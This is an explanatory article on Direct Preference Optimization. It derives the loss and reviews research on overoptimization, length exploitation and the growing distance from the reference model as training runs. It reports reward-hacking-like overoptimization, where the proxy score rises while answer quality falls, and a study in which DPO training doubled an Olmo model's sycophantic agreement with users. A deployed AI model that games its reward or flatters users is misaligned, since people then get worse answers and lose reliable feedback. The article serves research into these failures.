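# Length exploitation and overoptimization in direct alignment algorithms such as DPO

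## How direct alignment trains a model from preference pairs

Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training shifts the model's probabilities so that it favours the chosen answer over the rejected one more strongly than before. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, the best-known of these methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) grouped DPO with similar methods under the name "direct alignment algorithms".

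Models trained this way can fail in two ways. In overoptimization, their answers improve for a while and then get worse as training continues. In length exploitation, their answers grow far longer than those in the preference data, with no matching gain in quality. Researchers had already seen both problems in the older method that DPO replaces, and DPO is easiest to understand as a shortcut for that method.

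### The older, two-stage method

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. Developers first fine-tune it on good example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) so that it follows instructions. They then train it on people's preferences, partly because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, each of the 170,000 dialogues ends with two model-written answers and a person's choice between them.

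A language model can also judge the answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes how the makers of Tülu 3, an open family of models from 2024, built their preference pairs. They collected model answers to 271,000 prompts and had GPT-4o score them. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer the rejected one. The GPT-4o scoring cost roughly 10,000 US dollars.

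To turn choices into something a model can learn from, the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, its chance rises to 95%. The derivation of DPO relies on the fact that these predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change them.

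In the first stage, developers train a separate reward model to estimate the hidden score. This model is usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For a chosen answer $y_w$ ("winner") and a rejected answer $y_l$ ("loser"), the training loss is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one.

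The second stage is reinforcement learning. The language model, which this literature calls the policy and writes as $\pi$, produces answers to prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm (most often PPO, proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy to earn higher scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

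Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that training starts from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. For each answer the policy writes, we take the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and the KL divergence is the average of these values. It is zero when the two models are identical.

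The penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model because the reward model was trained on the SFT model's answers, and its scores are reliable only for similar answers. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The coefficient beta sets the strength of the penalty.

This procedure works but is laborious. Language models generate text through discrete choices, so the objective can't be differentiated in the ordinary way. Training therefore uses reinforcement learning, which requires keeping several models in memory and generating text from the policy throughout.

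### Deriving DPO

The objective above has an exact solution for any given reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues rearranged that solution to express the reward in terms of the optimal policy. Lambert works through the algebra in four steps in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training.

First, solve for the best policy. Writing the KL divergence as an average lets both terms sit inside one expectation, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,]$. Dividing by beta and flipping the sign turns the problem into minimizing

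$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

This would itself be a KL divergence, between the policy and whatever stands in the denominator, if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't, because summed over all possible answers it does not come to 1. So divide it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. That sum does not depend on the policy, so the division shifts the objective by a constant and leaves the best policy where it was. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the optimum is

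$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula reweights each of the reference model's answers by its reward, and beta controls how strongly. If one answer's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, a beta of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 2.7, while a beta of 0.1 multiplies them by about 148.

Nobody can use this formula directly, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. The second step gets round that by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

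$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The third step substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels. The probability of the judge's choice can then be written in terms of two language models, without a reward model.

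The last step replaces the unknown optimum $\pi^{*}$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and fits it to the labels by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

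Three terms for parts of this formula recur below. The log-ratio of an answer is the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The implicit reward is beta times the log-ratio, and is in effect the score the trained model assigns to the answer. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one.

Rafailov and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under mild assumptions, DPO can represent any preferences that a separate reward model could. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy, and every group of functions related in this way contains one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The theorem does not guarantee that training on a finite set of pairs will find the right reward function.

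Rafailov and colleagues (2024) write the general loss for this family of methods as the average of $g(\text{margin})$ over the pairs, where $g$ is a convex function. DPO uses the logistic loss, $g(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$. Other choices of $g$ give methods such as IPO and SLiC.

### One pair in numbers

Suppose beta is 0.1 and, partway through training, the chosen answer in a pair has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3. The model now gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and the rejected answer about one twentieth. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is about 0.62, which means that, under the Bradley-Terry model, these rewards imply a 62% chance that the chosen answer is preferred. The loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47, down from log 2, or about 0.69, at the start of training,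 when both log-ratios were zero.

How hard does this pair still push on the model? The gradient of the loss for a single pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

where $m$ is the margin. A training step goes against the gradient, so the bracket pulls the chosen answer up and pushes the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights the pair by how wrong the model still is about it. Here it equals $\sigma(-0.5)$, about 0.38. It was 0.5 at the start, and it would be 0.62 if the model had the two answers the wrong way round by the same margin. When Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the model could degenerate. The weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so a pair that the model already orders correctly goes on pushing, ever more faintly.

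The same two log-ratios look quite different under another beta:

| Beta | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With a beta of 0.5 and a gap of 5 between the two log-ratios, the loss on the pair is already low, so the pair has little further effect on training. To get the loss equally low, the gap would have to grow to 25 with a beta of 0.1, and to 50 with a beta of 0.05. In this sense, a smaller beta allows the model to move further from the reference model.

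The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. Log-ratios of −2 and −7 give the same margin, loss and weight as +2 and −3, even though in the first case the chosen answer has become less likely than it was at the start. Lambert points out that this happens in practice, citing a run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widens while the probability of the chosen answers declines.

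### A log-ratio is a sum over tokens

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})},$$

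where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The log-ratio of +2 in the example could come from a single token that has become 7.4 times as likely. It could equally come from a hundred tokens that have each become 2% more likely. Three hundred tokens with the same 2% would add up to about +6.

Standard DPO uses the summed log-ratio without dividing it by the length of the answer. Some current recipes do divide by length, which puts their beta values on a different scale. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a length-normalized run on an Olmo 2 model with a beta of 5. For a 100-token answer, this is equivalent to multiplying the summed log-ratio by 0.05, so the large beta does not mean that the model is tightly constrained to stay close to the reference model.

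### What "offline" means

DPO is an offline method, which means it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs that exists before training begins. At each step, the program takes some of these pairs, computes the probability the current model assigns to each answer, and updates the model. The model generates no answers during training, so no judge grades its current outputs. The reference model's probabilities for the stored answers never change, so it isn't needed during training if they are computed beforehand. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer* describes this approach, which Lambert estimates cuts peak memory by about half. Lambert's code for the loss is four lines long.

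In the original DPO outline, the reference model writes both answers in every pair and people then label them, so the data at least starts close to the model's own output. But developers prefer to reuse public datasets, in which other models wrote many of the answers. When the model that wrote a dataset's answers was unavailable, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen answers and used the result as the reference, to narrow the gap between the reference model and the data.

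Working offline also changes the role of beta. In the two-stage method, the KL penalty applies to answers the policy has just generated, and some developers adjust it during the run as the measured divergence rises. In DPO, beta only multiplies the log-ratios of stored answers, and training never measures the KL divergence. The derivation links beta to distance from the reference model, but it assumes an exact optimum over all possible answers, many more than the stored pairs cover. Researchers therefore find out a run's KL budget, the KL divergence it ends up using, by sampling from the finished model.

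Online DPO restores sampling during training. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of small models for which the current model wrote two answers to each prompt at every stage of training, and a reward model ranked them. The paper reports that this matched human preferences significantly better than the offline variant did. Online DPO also takes more compute. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an online DPO run for an 8-billion-parameter model on 24 machines, eight of which only supplied the judge's labels, while *WildTrace* (2026) reports an offline DPO run on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that needed eight GPUs.

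### DPO in current training recipes

The early results explain why DPO spread. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Their largest models had 6 billion parameters. They also asked whether a slight decline in performance late in one of their dialogue runs was a case of overoptimization. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports that by March 2024, nine of the top ten models on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models had used DPO in training.

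Since then DPO has mostly become a middle stage of training. *Tulu 3* (2024) used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and settled on a length-normalized form of DPO after trying several variants. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) kept the same order of stages for a fully open family of models, with 200,000 preference pairs for the versions that reason at length before answering and about 260,000 for the versions that answer directly. For many of these pairs, a large model (Qwen3 32B) wrote the chosen answer and a much smaller one from the same series (Qwen3 0.6B) wrote the rejected answer, so the difference in ability served as the label and no judge was used.

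The DPO stage produced much of the improvement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that answers directly. The model scored 6.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after SFT, 23.5% after DPO and 44.3% after reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality that corrects for length, its score rose from 21.8 to 43.3 after DPO, then fell to 40.9 after reinforcement learning.

Releases from 2026 continue the practice. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reuses the Olmo 3 preference data for a model with a different architecture. The recipe in *Limite 1B* (2026) includes one pass of offline, length-normalized DPO after distillation from a larger model. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 is trained with offline DPO and then online DPO, while the smaller version gets only online DPO. Other developers rely on reinforcement learning for this stage. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a final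 round of reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve instruction following and general interaction quality.

Lambert, who worked on both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". He suspects that most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. That seems a fair reading of the public recipes, though the closed ones are hard to check. On that reading, DPO is most firmly established in open models, where its faults can persist through later training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 showed sycophantic agreement, which means going along with whatever the user asserts. The rate more than doubled during the DPO stage, and the reinforcement learning that followed did not remove it.

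## Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the two-stage method, the target is the reward model's score, which only estimates what people prefer. When training pushes that score too far, it keeps rising while the answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) named this effect "overoptimization". Later work on DPO reused the paper's experimental design, its axes and one of its formulas.

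### The original experiment

Plotting the decline requires a measure of true quality, and collecting enough human judgements for whole curves is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. They treated its score as true quality by definition and called it the gold reward model.

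They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores along the way.

Some runs used PPO, and others used best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, but it does change which answers are likely. The resulting KL divergence is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

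One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it picked one about a tornado, with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of only −0.34. Out of 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Scores on single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

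Gao and colleagues plotted these averages against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. They found that the gold score $R$ followed a different formula for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

Gao and colleagues write the coefficients as alpha and beta, but here they are $a$ and $b$ because beta already has another meaning. The coefficient $a$ governs the early rise, and $b$ governs how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10, the formula predicted the new results.

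Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL. More labels also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered much less than the size of the proxy. A 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL.

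Adding a KL penalty to the PPO objective did not improve the gold score at any given KL. It only made the run converge earlier, an effect similar to early stopping. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding could depend heavily on their training settings.

If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed, the noise can't explain why quality falls instead of leveling off. Picking answers by proxy score selects partly for quality and partly for noise. If quality and noise have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will be, on average, 1 point above average in quality. The gain in quality is only half the gain in proxy score, but a higher proxy score always goes with higher expected quality.

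Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers that differ from anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may learn to keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. They had seen optimized models write very long answers to prompts that called for short ones.

### The same roles in DPO

In DPO, the implicit reward takes the role of the proxy. Rafailov and colleagues tested in June 2024 whether optimizing it goes wrong in the way that optimizing Gao's proxies did. Their experiment matches the earlier one as follows:

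| Role | Gao and colleagues | Rafailov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the preference labels | Gold reward model | People |
| Proxy | Separate reward model | Implicit reward of the model in training |
| Gold quality | Score from the gold reward model | Win rate given by GPT-4 Turbo |
| What sets the KL budget | Length of the PPO run, or n | Beta and training time |

The match with Gao's setup is imperfect because in DPO the proxy and the policy are the same network, so nobody can enlarge one while holding the other fixed. The gold measure is also less closely tied to the training labels. Gao's gold model both labelled the pairs and graded the results, whereas here people labelled the pairs and GPT-4 Turbo graded the results. A model could learn the labellers' preferences perfectly and still score worse if GPT-4 Turbo's preferences differ. Rafailov and colleagues concede that reward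 hacking is not well defined for these methods, but they can show whether the same curve appears.

### The win-rate curves

Their main task was summarizing Reddit posts. They used 92,000 pairs of summaries from the TL;DR dataset, each with one preferred and one rejected summary. They fine-tuned three open language models from the Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on TL;DR summaries. They then trained each model with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of beta, for a total of 63 configurations, 21 of them DPO. Each run made one pass through the data, and they saved four intermediate checkpoints per run.

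To grade a checkpoint, they had it summarize 256 posts from outside the training set. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each summary with the one in the dataset, presented in random order because the judge's choice can depend on which comes first. The checkpoint's win rate is the share of comparisons it won. They also measured its KL divergence from the reference model and plotted win rate against $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, with one point per checkpoint.

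As beta fell and the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose to a peak and then declined. This happened with DPO, IPO and SLiC, though IPO was less prone to the decline than the other two. It also happened with a length-penalized version of DPO.

The same thing happened within single runs. With a small beta, most runs had their best win rate within the first 25% of the epoch, and after that the win rate fell while the KL kept growing. That quarter of the dataset is only about 180 updates of 128 pairs each, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because each run had only four checkpoints before its end.

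Model size had a large effect. At the same values of beta, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference model than the larger models did, and its win rate was lower and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization.

This looks at odds with Gao's finding that the size of the language model hardly affects where quality peaks. The results probably differ because a small DPO model is also a small proxy reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that small proxies fail sooner. Rafailov's experiment can't separate the effect of language model size from that of proxy size, but its result is what we would expect if the quality of the implicit reward is what matters.

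A win rate near 50% measured on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a difference of 4 or 5 points between two checkpoints could be chance. The evidence for the hump is that the same shape recurs across betas, model sizes and loss functions. GPT-4's biases, including a preference for longer answers, also distort the measured win rates. If the overoptimized summaries were longer, the true decline could be steeper than the measured one.

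Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether the result held beyond Pythia and summarization. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and found similar trends when they plotted its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, against KL for different betas.

### The fitted curve

Somewhat to their surprise, Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits the DPO results, with the win rate in place of the gold score:

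$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

The position of the peak follows from the derivative, which is $a - b\log d - b$. It equals zero when $\log d = a/b - 1$, so quality peaks at

$$d^{*} = e^{\,a/b-1}.$$

The second derivative is $-b/d$, which is negative, so $R$ has a maximum at $d^{*}$. Substituting $b\log d^{*} = a - b$ into the formula reduces the bracket to $a - (a - b) = b$, so $R(d^{*}) = b\,d^{*}$.

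Take $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.15$, values chosen for easy arithmetic. Then $a/b - 1 = 1$, so the peak lies at $d^{*} = e \approx 2.7$, which is a KL of about 7.4. The height is $0.15 \times 2.7 \approx 0.41$. Here is the curve at a few other points:

| KL | $d$ | $R(d)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.39 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.34 |
| 54.6 | 7.4 | 0 |

The policy reaches nearly three quarters of the possible gain by a KL of 1, and the peak is broad, so stopping at a KL of 4 loses very little. The gain also declines slowly after the peak. In this formula it falls to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is always $e$ times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the peak KL.

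The peak is sensitive to the coefficients because the ratio $a/b$ appears in an exponent. Lowering $b$ from 0.15 to 0.10 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to 54.6 and raises its height from 0.41 to 0.74. Small errors in a fit can therefore move the predicted peak a long way, especially if few measured points lie beyond it.

The formula also has a problem at its starting point. As $d$ approaches zero, so does $R$. That was correct for Gao and colleagues, who shifted all their scores so that the initial model's average was zero. A win rate has no such zero. Before DPO begins, the fine-tuned model already wins some of its comparisons with the dataset's summaries. The natural repair is to add the starting win rate $w_0$ as a constant, or equivalently to fit only the gain:

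$$\text{win rate}(d) = w_0 + d\,(a - b\log d).$$

Rafailov and colleagues' equation has no such constant, which can matter. Suppose a model starts at a win rate of 35% and peaks at 60% when $d = 3$. A curve that starts from zero and has that peak needs $b = 0.2$ and $a \approx 0.42$, and it predicts a win rate of 37% at $d = 6$. With the constant included, a curve with the same peak has $b \approx 0.083$ and $a \approx 0.17$ for the part above 35%, and it predicts 50% at $d = 6$. The constant affects how much we can learn about the decline from the fitted coefficients, but not whether the measured win rates fall.

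Gao and colleagues knew that the formula has another flaw near zero, where its slope is infinite, which can't be right. They tried versions with a finite slope, but these either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient. At the far end of the range, the formula falls without limit, but a win rate can't go below zero. The formula is therefore best read as describing the middle of the range.

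Rafailov and colleagues compared this law with two alternatives. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. A quadratic in $d$ that starts from zero is Gao's formula for best-of-n sampling, so the data don't show which of Gao's two formulas DPO follows, or whether it follows either.

The quadratic in KL does badly because of its shape. If every curve starts from zero and peaks at a KL of 7.4, the quadratic in KL returns to zero at a KL of 14.8, the quadratic in $d$ at 29.6, and the law at 54.6. The last two fit the measured win rates better because they rise fast and decline slowly. Telling the quadratic in $d$ and the law apart would require fitting both on low KLs and checking which predicts the results at higher KLs, as Gao and colleagues did for best-of-n.

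Best-of-n sampling with a perfect judge gives a theoretical reason to expect the fast rise. If answer quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ answers is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average when $n$ is large. The KL divergence is about $\log n$, so the gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, and doubling the gain takes four times the KL.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model of this kind no policy can beat that figure. They also asked how much a policy can gain from a limited number of labels. With $M$ comparisons, the labels involve at most $2M$ answers, and a policy can't do better than to pick the best of those that suit the prompt. Putting both limits together, the gain is at most

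$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL budget and $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. With 92,000 comparisons, the second limit is about 12 even in the most favourable case, $p = 1$. A KL budget beyond that would buy nothing in this model.

Because the logarithm grows slowly, increasing the number of comparisons from 92,000 to 920,000 would raise the limit only from about 12 to about 14. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Their experiments used separate proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, so they did not test DPO. The upper limit is more general because its proof lets the policy depend on the labels in any way.

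But the limit only flattens out as $K$ grows, so a shortage of labels explains why the gains stop but not why quality falls after the peak.

### Is it just overfitting?

In ordinary overfitting, a model learns accidental features of its training examples. Its loss on those examples keeps falling while its loss on new examples from the same source begins to rise. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) treats DPO's decline as overfitting. It reserves the term "reward over-optimization" for methods that use a reward model during training, and it reports that DPO outperformed PPO in its experiments because PPO suffered from severe reward over-optimization and DPO did not.

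The timing of the decline counts against this view. Overfitting typically occurs when a model trains on the same examples repeatedly, but the Pythia models got worse during their first pass through the data. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model can learn accidental features from an example after training on it only once.

A better test is to check the model on preference pairs that were not in its training data. If overfitting were the cause, checkpoints that write worse answers should also do worse on these pairs. Rafailov and colleagues computed each checkpoint's loss and implicit-reward accuracy on pairs from their held-out prompts. Implicit-reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one.

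For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. For IPO the correlation was weakly positive, but it came entirely from differences between model sizes, because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among checkpoints of the same size, accuracy did not predict win rate. The results for the loss were similar. The accuracy result deserves more weight because losses at different betas are hard to compare, whereas accuracy depends only on which of the two implicit rewards is higher.

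With separate reward models, by contrast, Gao and colleagues found what they call weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimization, regardless of model size and the amount of training data. A DPO model can rank two existing answers well but still write bad ones.

A small example from *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that this can happen without any sampling noise. There are three possible answers, and two models spread their probability over them as follows:

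| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | DPO loss | Win rate against the initial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Model 2 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Model 1 has the lower loss, but its win rate is very slightly lower and it has moved further from the initial model. A step that improves the DPO loss therefore need not improve the answers or keep the model closer to where it began. The loss and the KL-penalized objective share the same best policy, but they can rank two imperfect policies differently, and every policy in practice is imperfect.

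The dispute is partly about terminology. Gao and colleagues point out that overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law, where the score on a finite sample is the proxy and performance on new examples is the real goal. DPO may well overfit in this sense when it trains for many epochs. But the narrower claim is that its answers get worse because it has fitted its training pairs too closely. If so, results on held-out pairs should also get worse, and in these experiments they did not.

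The usual way to decide when to stop a training run is to watch the loss on held-out data and stop when it rises. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) calls this unreliable for DPO, because validation loss is only a rough proxy for the quality of the model's answers. The alternative is to generate answers at each checkpoint and have a person or an automated judge rate them, which brings back some of the work that offline training avoids.

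### Later and larger models

The 2024 results come from models of at most 6.9 billion parameters, mostly on one task and with one judge. Rafailov and colleagues said they lacked the computing power to go further. They also used one learning rate, although the learning rate, like beta, affects how far a model moves from the reference model. Later experiments address some of these limitations.

The closest replication is by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. They trained Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on TL;DR for two epochs, with three random seeds. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold reward model to label the training pairs and grade the results. With beta at 0.01, DPO and most of the existing remedies they tested peaked after 30% to 40% of the data, then declined as the KL grew. The labels and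 grades came from the same model, so disagreement between judge and labellers can't explain the decline, which makes this the best answer so far to that doubt about the 2024 experiment.

Two studies from 2026 used somewhat larger models and trained for longer. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs, with GPT-4 as the judge. By the second epoch, the DPO model's win rate against its own reference model had dropped well below 50%, so training had made the model worse. Barla and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and found that DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose for a few epochs and then dropped.

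These results show the same rise and fall in newer models, and Barla's also show it in general chat. They are less helpful for judging the role of overfitting, because overfitting would also produce a decline after several passes through the same pairs. The chat models kept improving for whole epochs, while the Pythia models with small betas peaked within a quarter of one. The studies differ in model, data, beta and learning rate, so we can't tell which of these explains the difference in timing. A quarter of an epoch is therefore not a general rule for when to stop.

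The same pattern appears when beta varies and training time is fixed. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who loosened the KL constraint on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model step by step. The model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.36 to 16.25, then declined as they loosened the constraint further.

All of these studies use a model to judge which answer is better. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) offers a check that doesn't need one. Its models turn conversational requests into settings for an audio equalizer, and the output must follow a strict format, so a program can tell whether an answer is valid. On test requests unlike the training data, DPO models trained with a low beta often failed to produce the right format. Models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples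 fresh answers throughout training, always produced it, even with beta set to zero. Very large betas also caused problems, because they kept the model so close to its starting point that it had difficulty learning the format.

The task is narrow, and a broken format is a cruder fault than a slightly worse summary, but this failure is hard to attribute to a judge's preferences. None of these studies repeats the 2024 sweep of betas, checkpoints and model sizes on models above 8 billion parameters. Within the Pythia family, the larger models declined less, so the decline may well be milder in much larger models, but these studies don't measure it.

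## Why offline training can favour answers nobody labelled

A DPO model can rank stored answers well and still write bad ones. In the two-stage method, the usual explanation is that the reward model overrates some of the new answers the policy produces during training. DPO generates no new answers during training, so its failures need a different explanation. Rafailov and colleagues argue that preference pairs leave most of the model's behaviour undetermined. Many policies fit the pairs equally well, and some of them mostly write answers that no judge saw.

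### What the loss leaves open

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it stays the same when both labelled answers become less likely by the same factor. For example, if their probabilities halve from 0.02 and 0.01, 0.015 of probability must go to other answers, and the loss is the same whichever answers receive it.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt has about $10^{141}$ possible answers of 30 tokens, and a preference dataset often labels just two of them. Rafailov and colleagues represent the log-ratios of all possible answers to all prompts as one long vector. Each labelled pair is then a row of numbers, with +1 in the chosen answer's place, −1 in the rejected answer's place and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the row by the vector gives the difference in log-ratios that enters the loss. The 92,000 rows of the TL;DR dataset can't determine so many unknowns,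 so the policy can change in a vast number of ways without affecting the loss.

The pairs also don't determine how a separate reward model trained on them scores unlabelled answers. But in the two-stage method, the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy writes, so it discourages the policy from moving towards unlabelled answers even when their scores are wrong. In DPO the policy is its own reward model, so when an unlabelled answer's score is arbitrary, so is the probability that the policy writes it.

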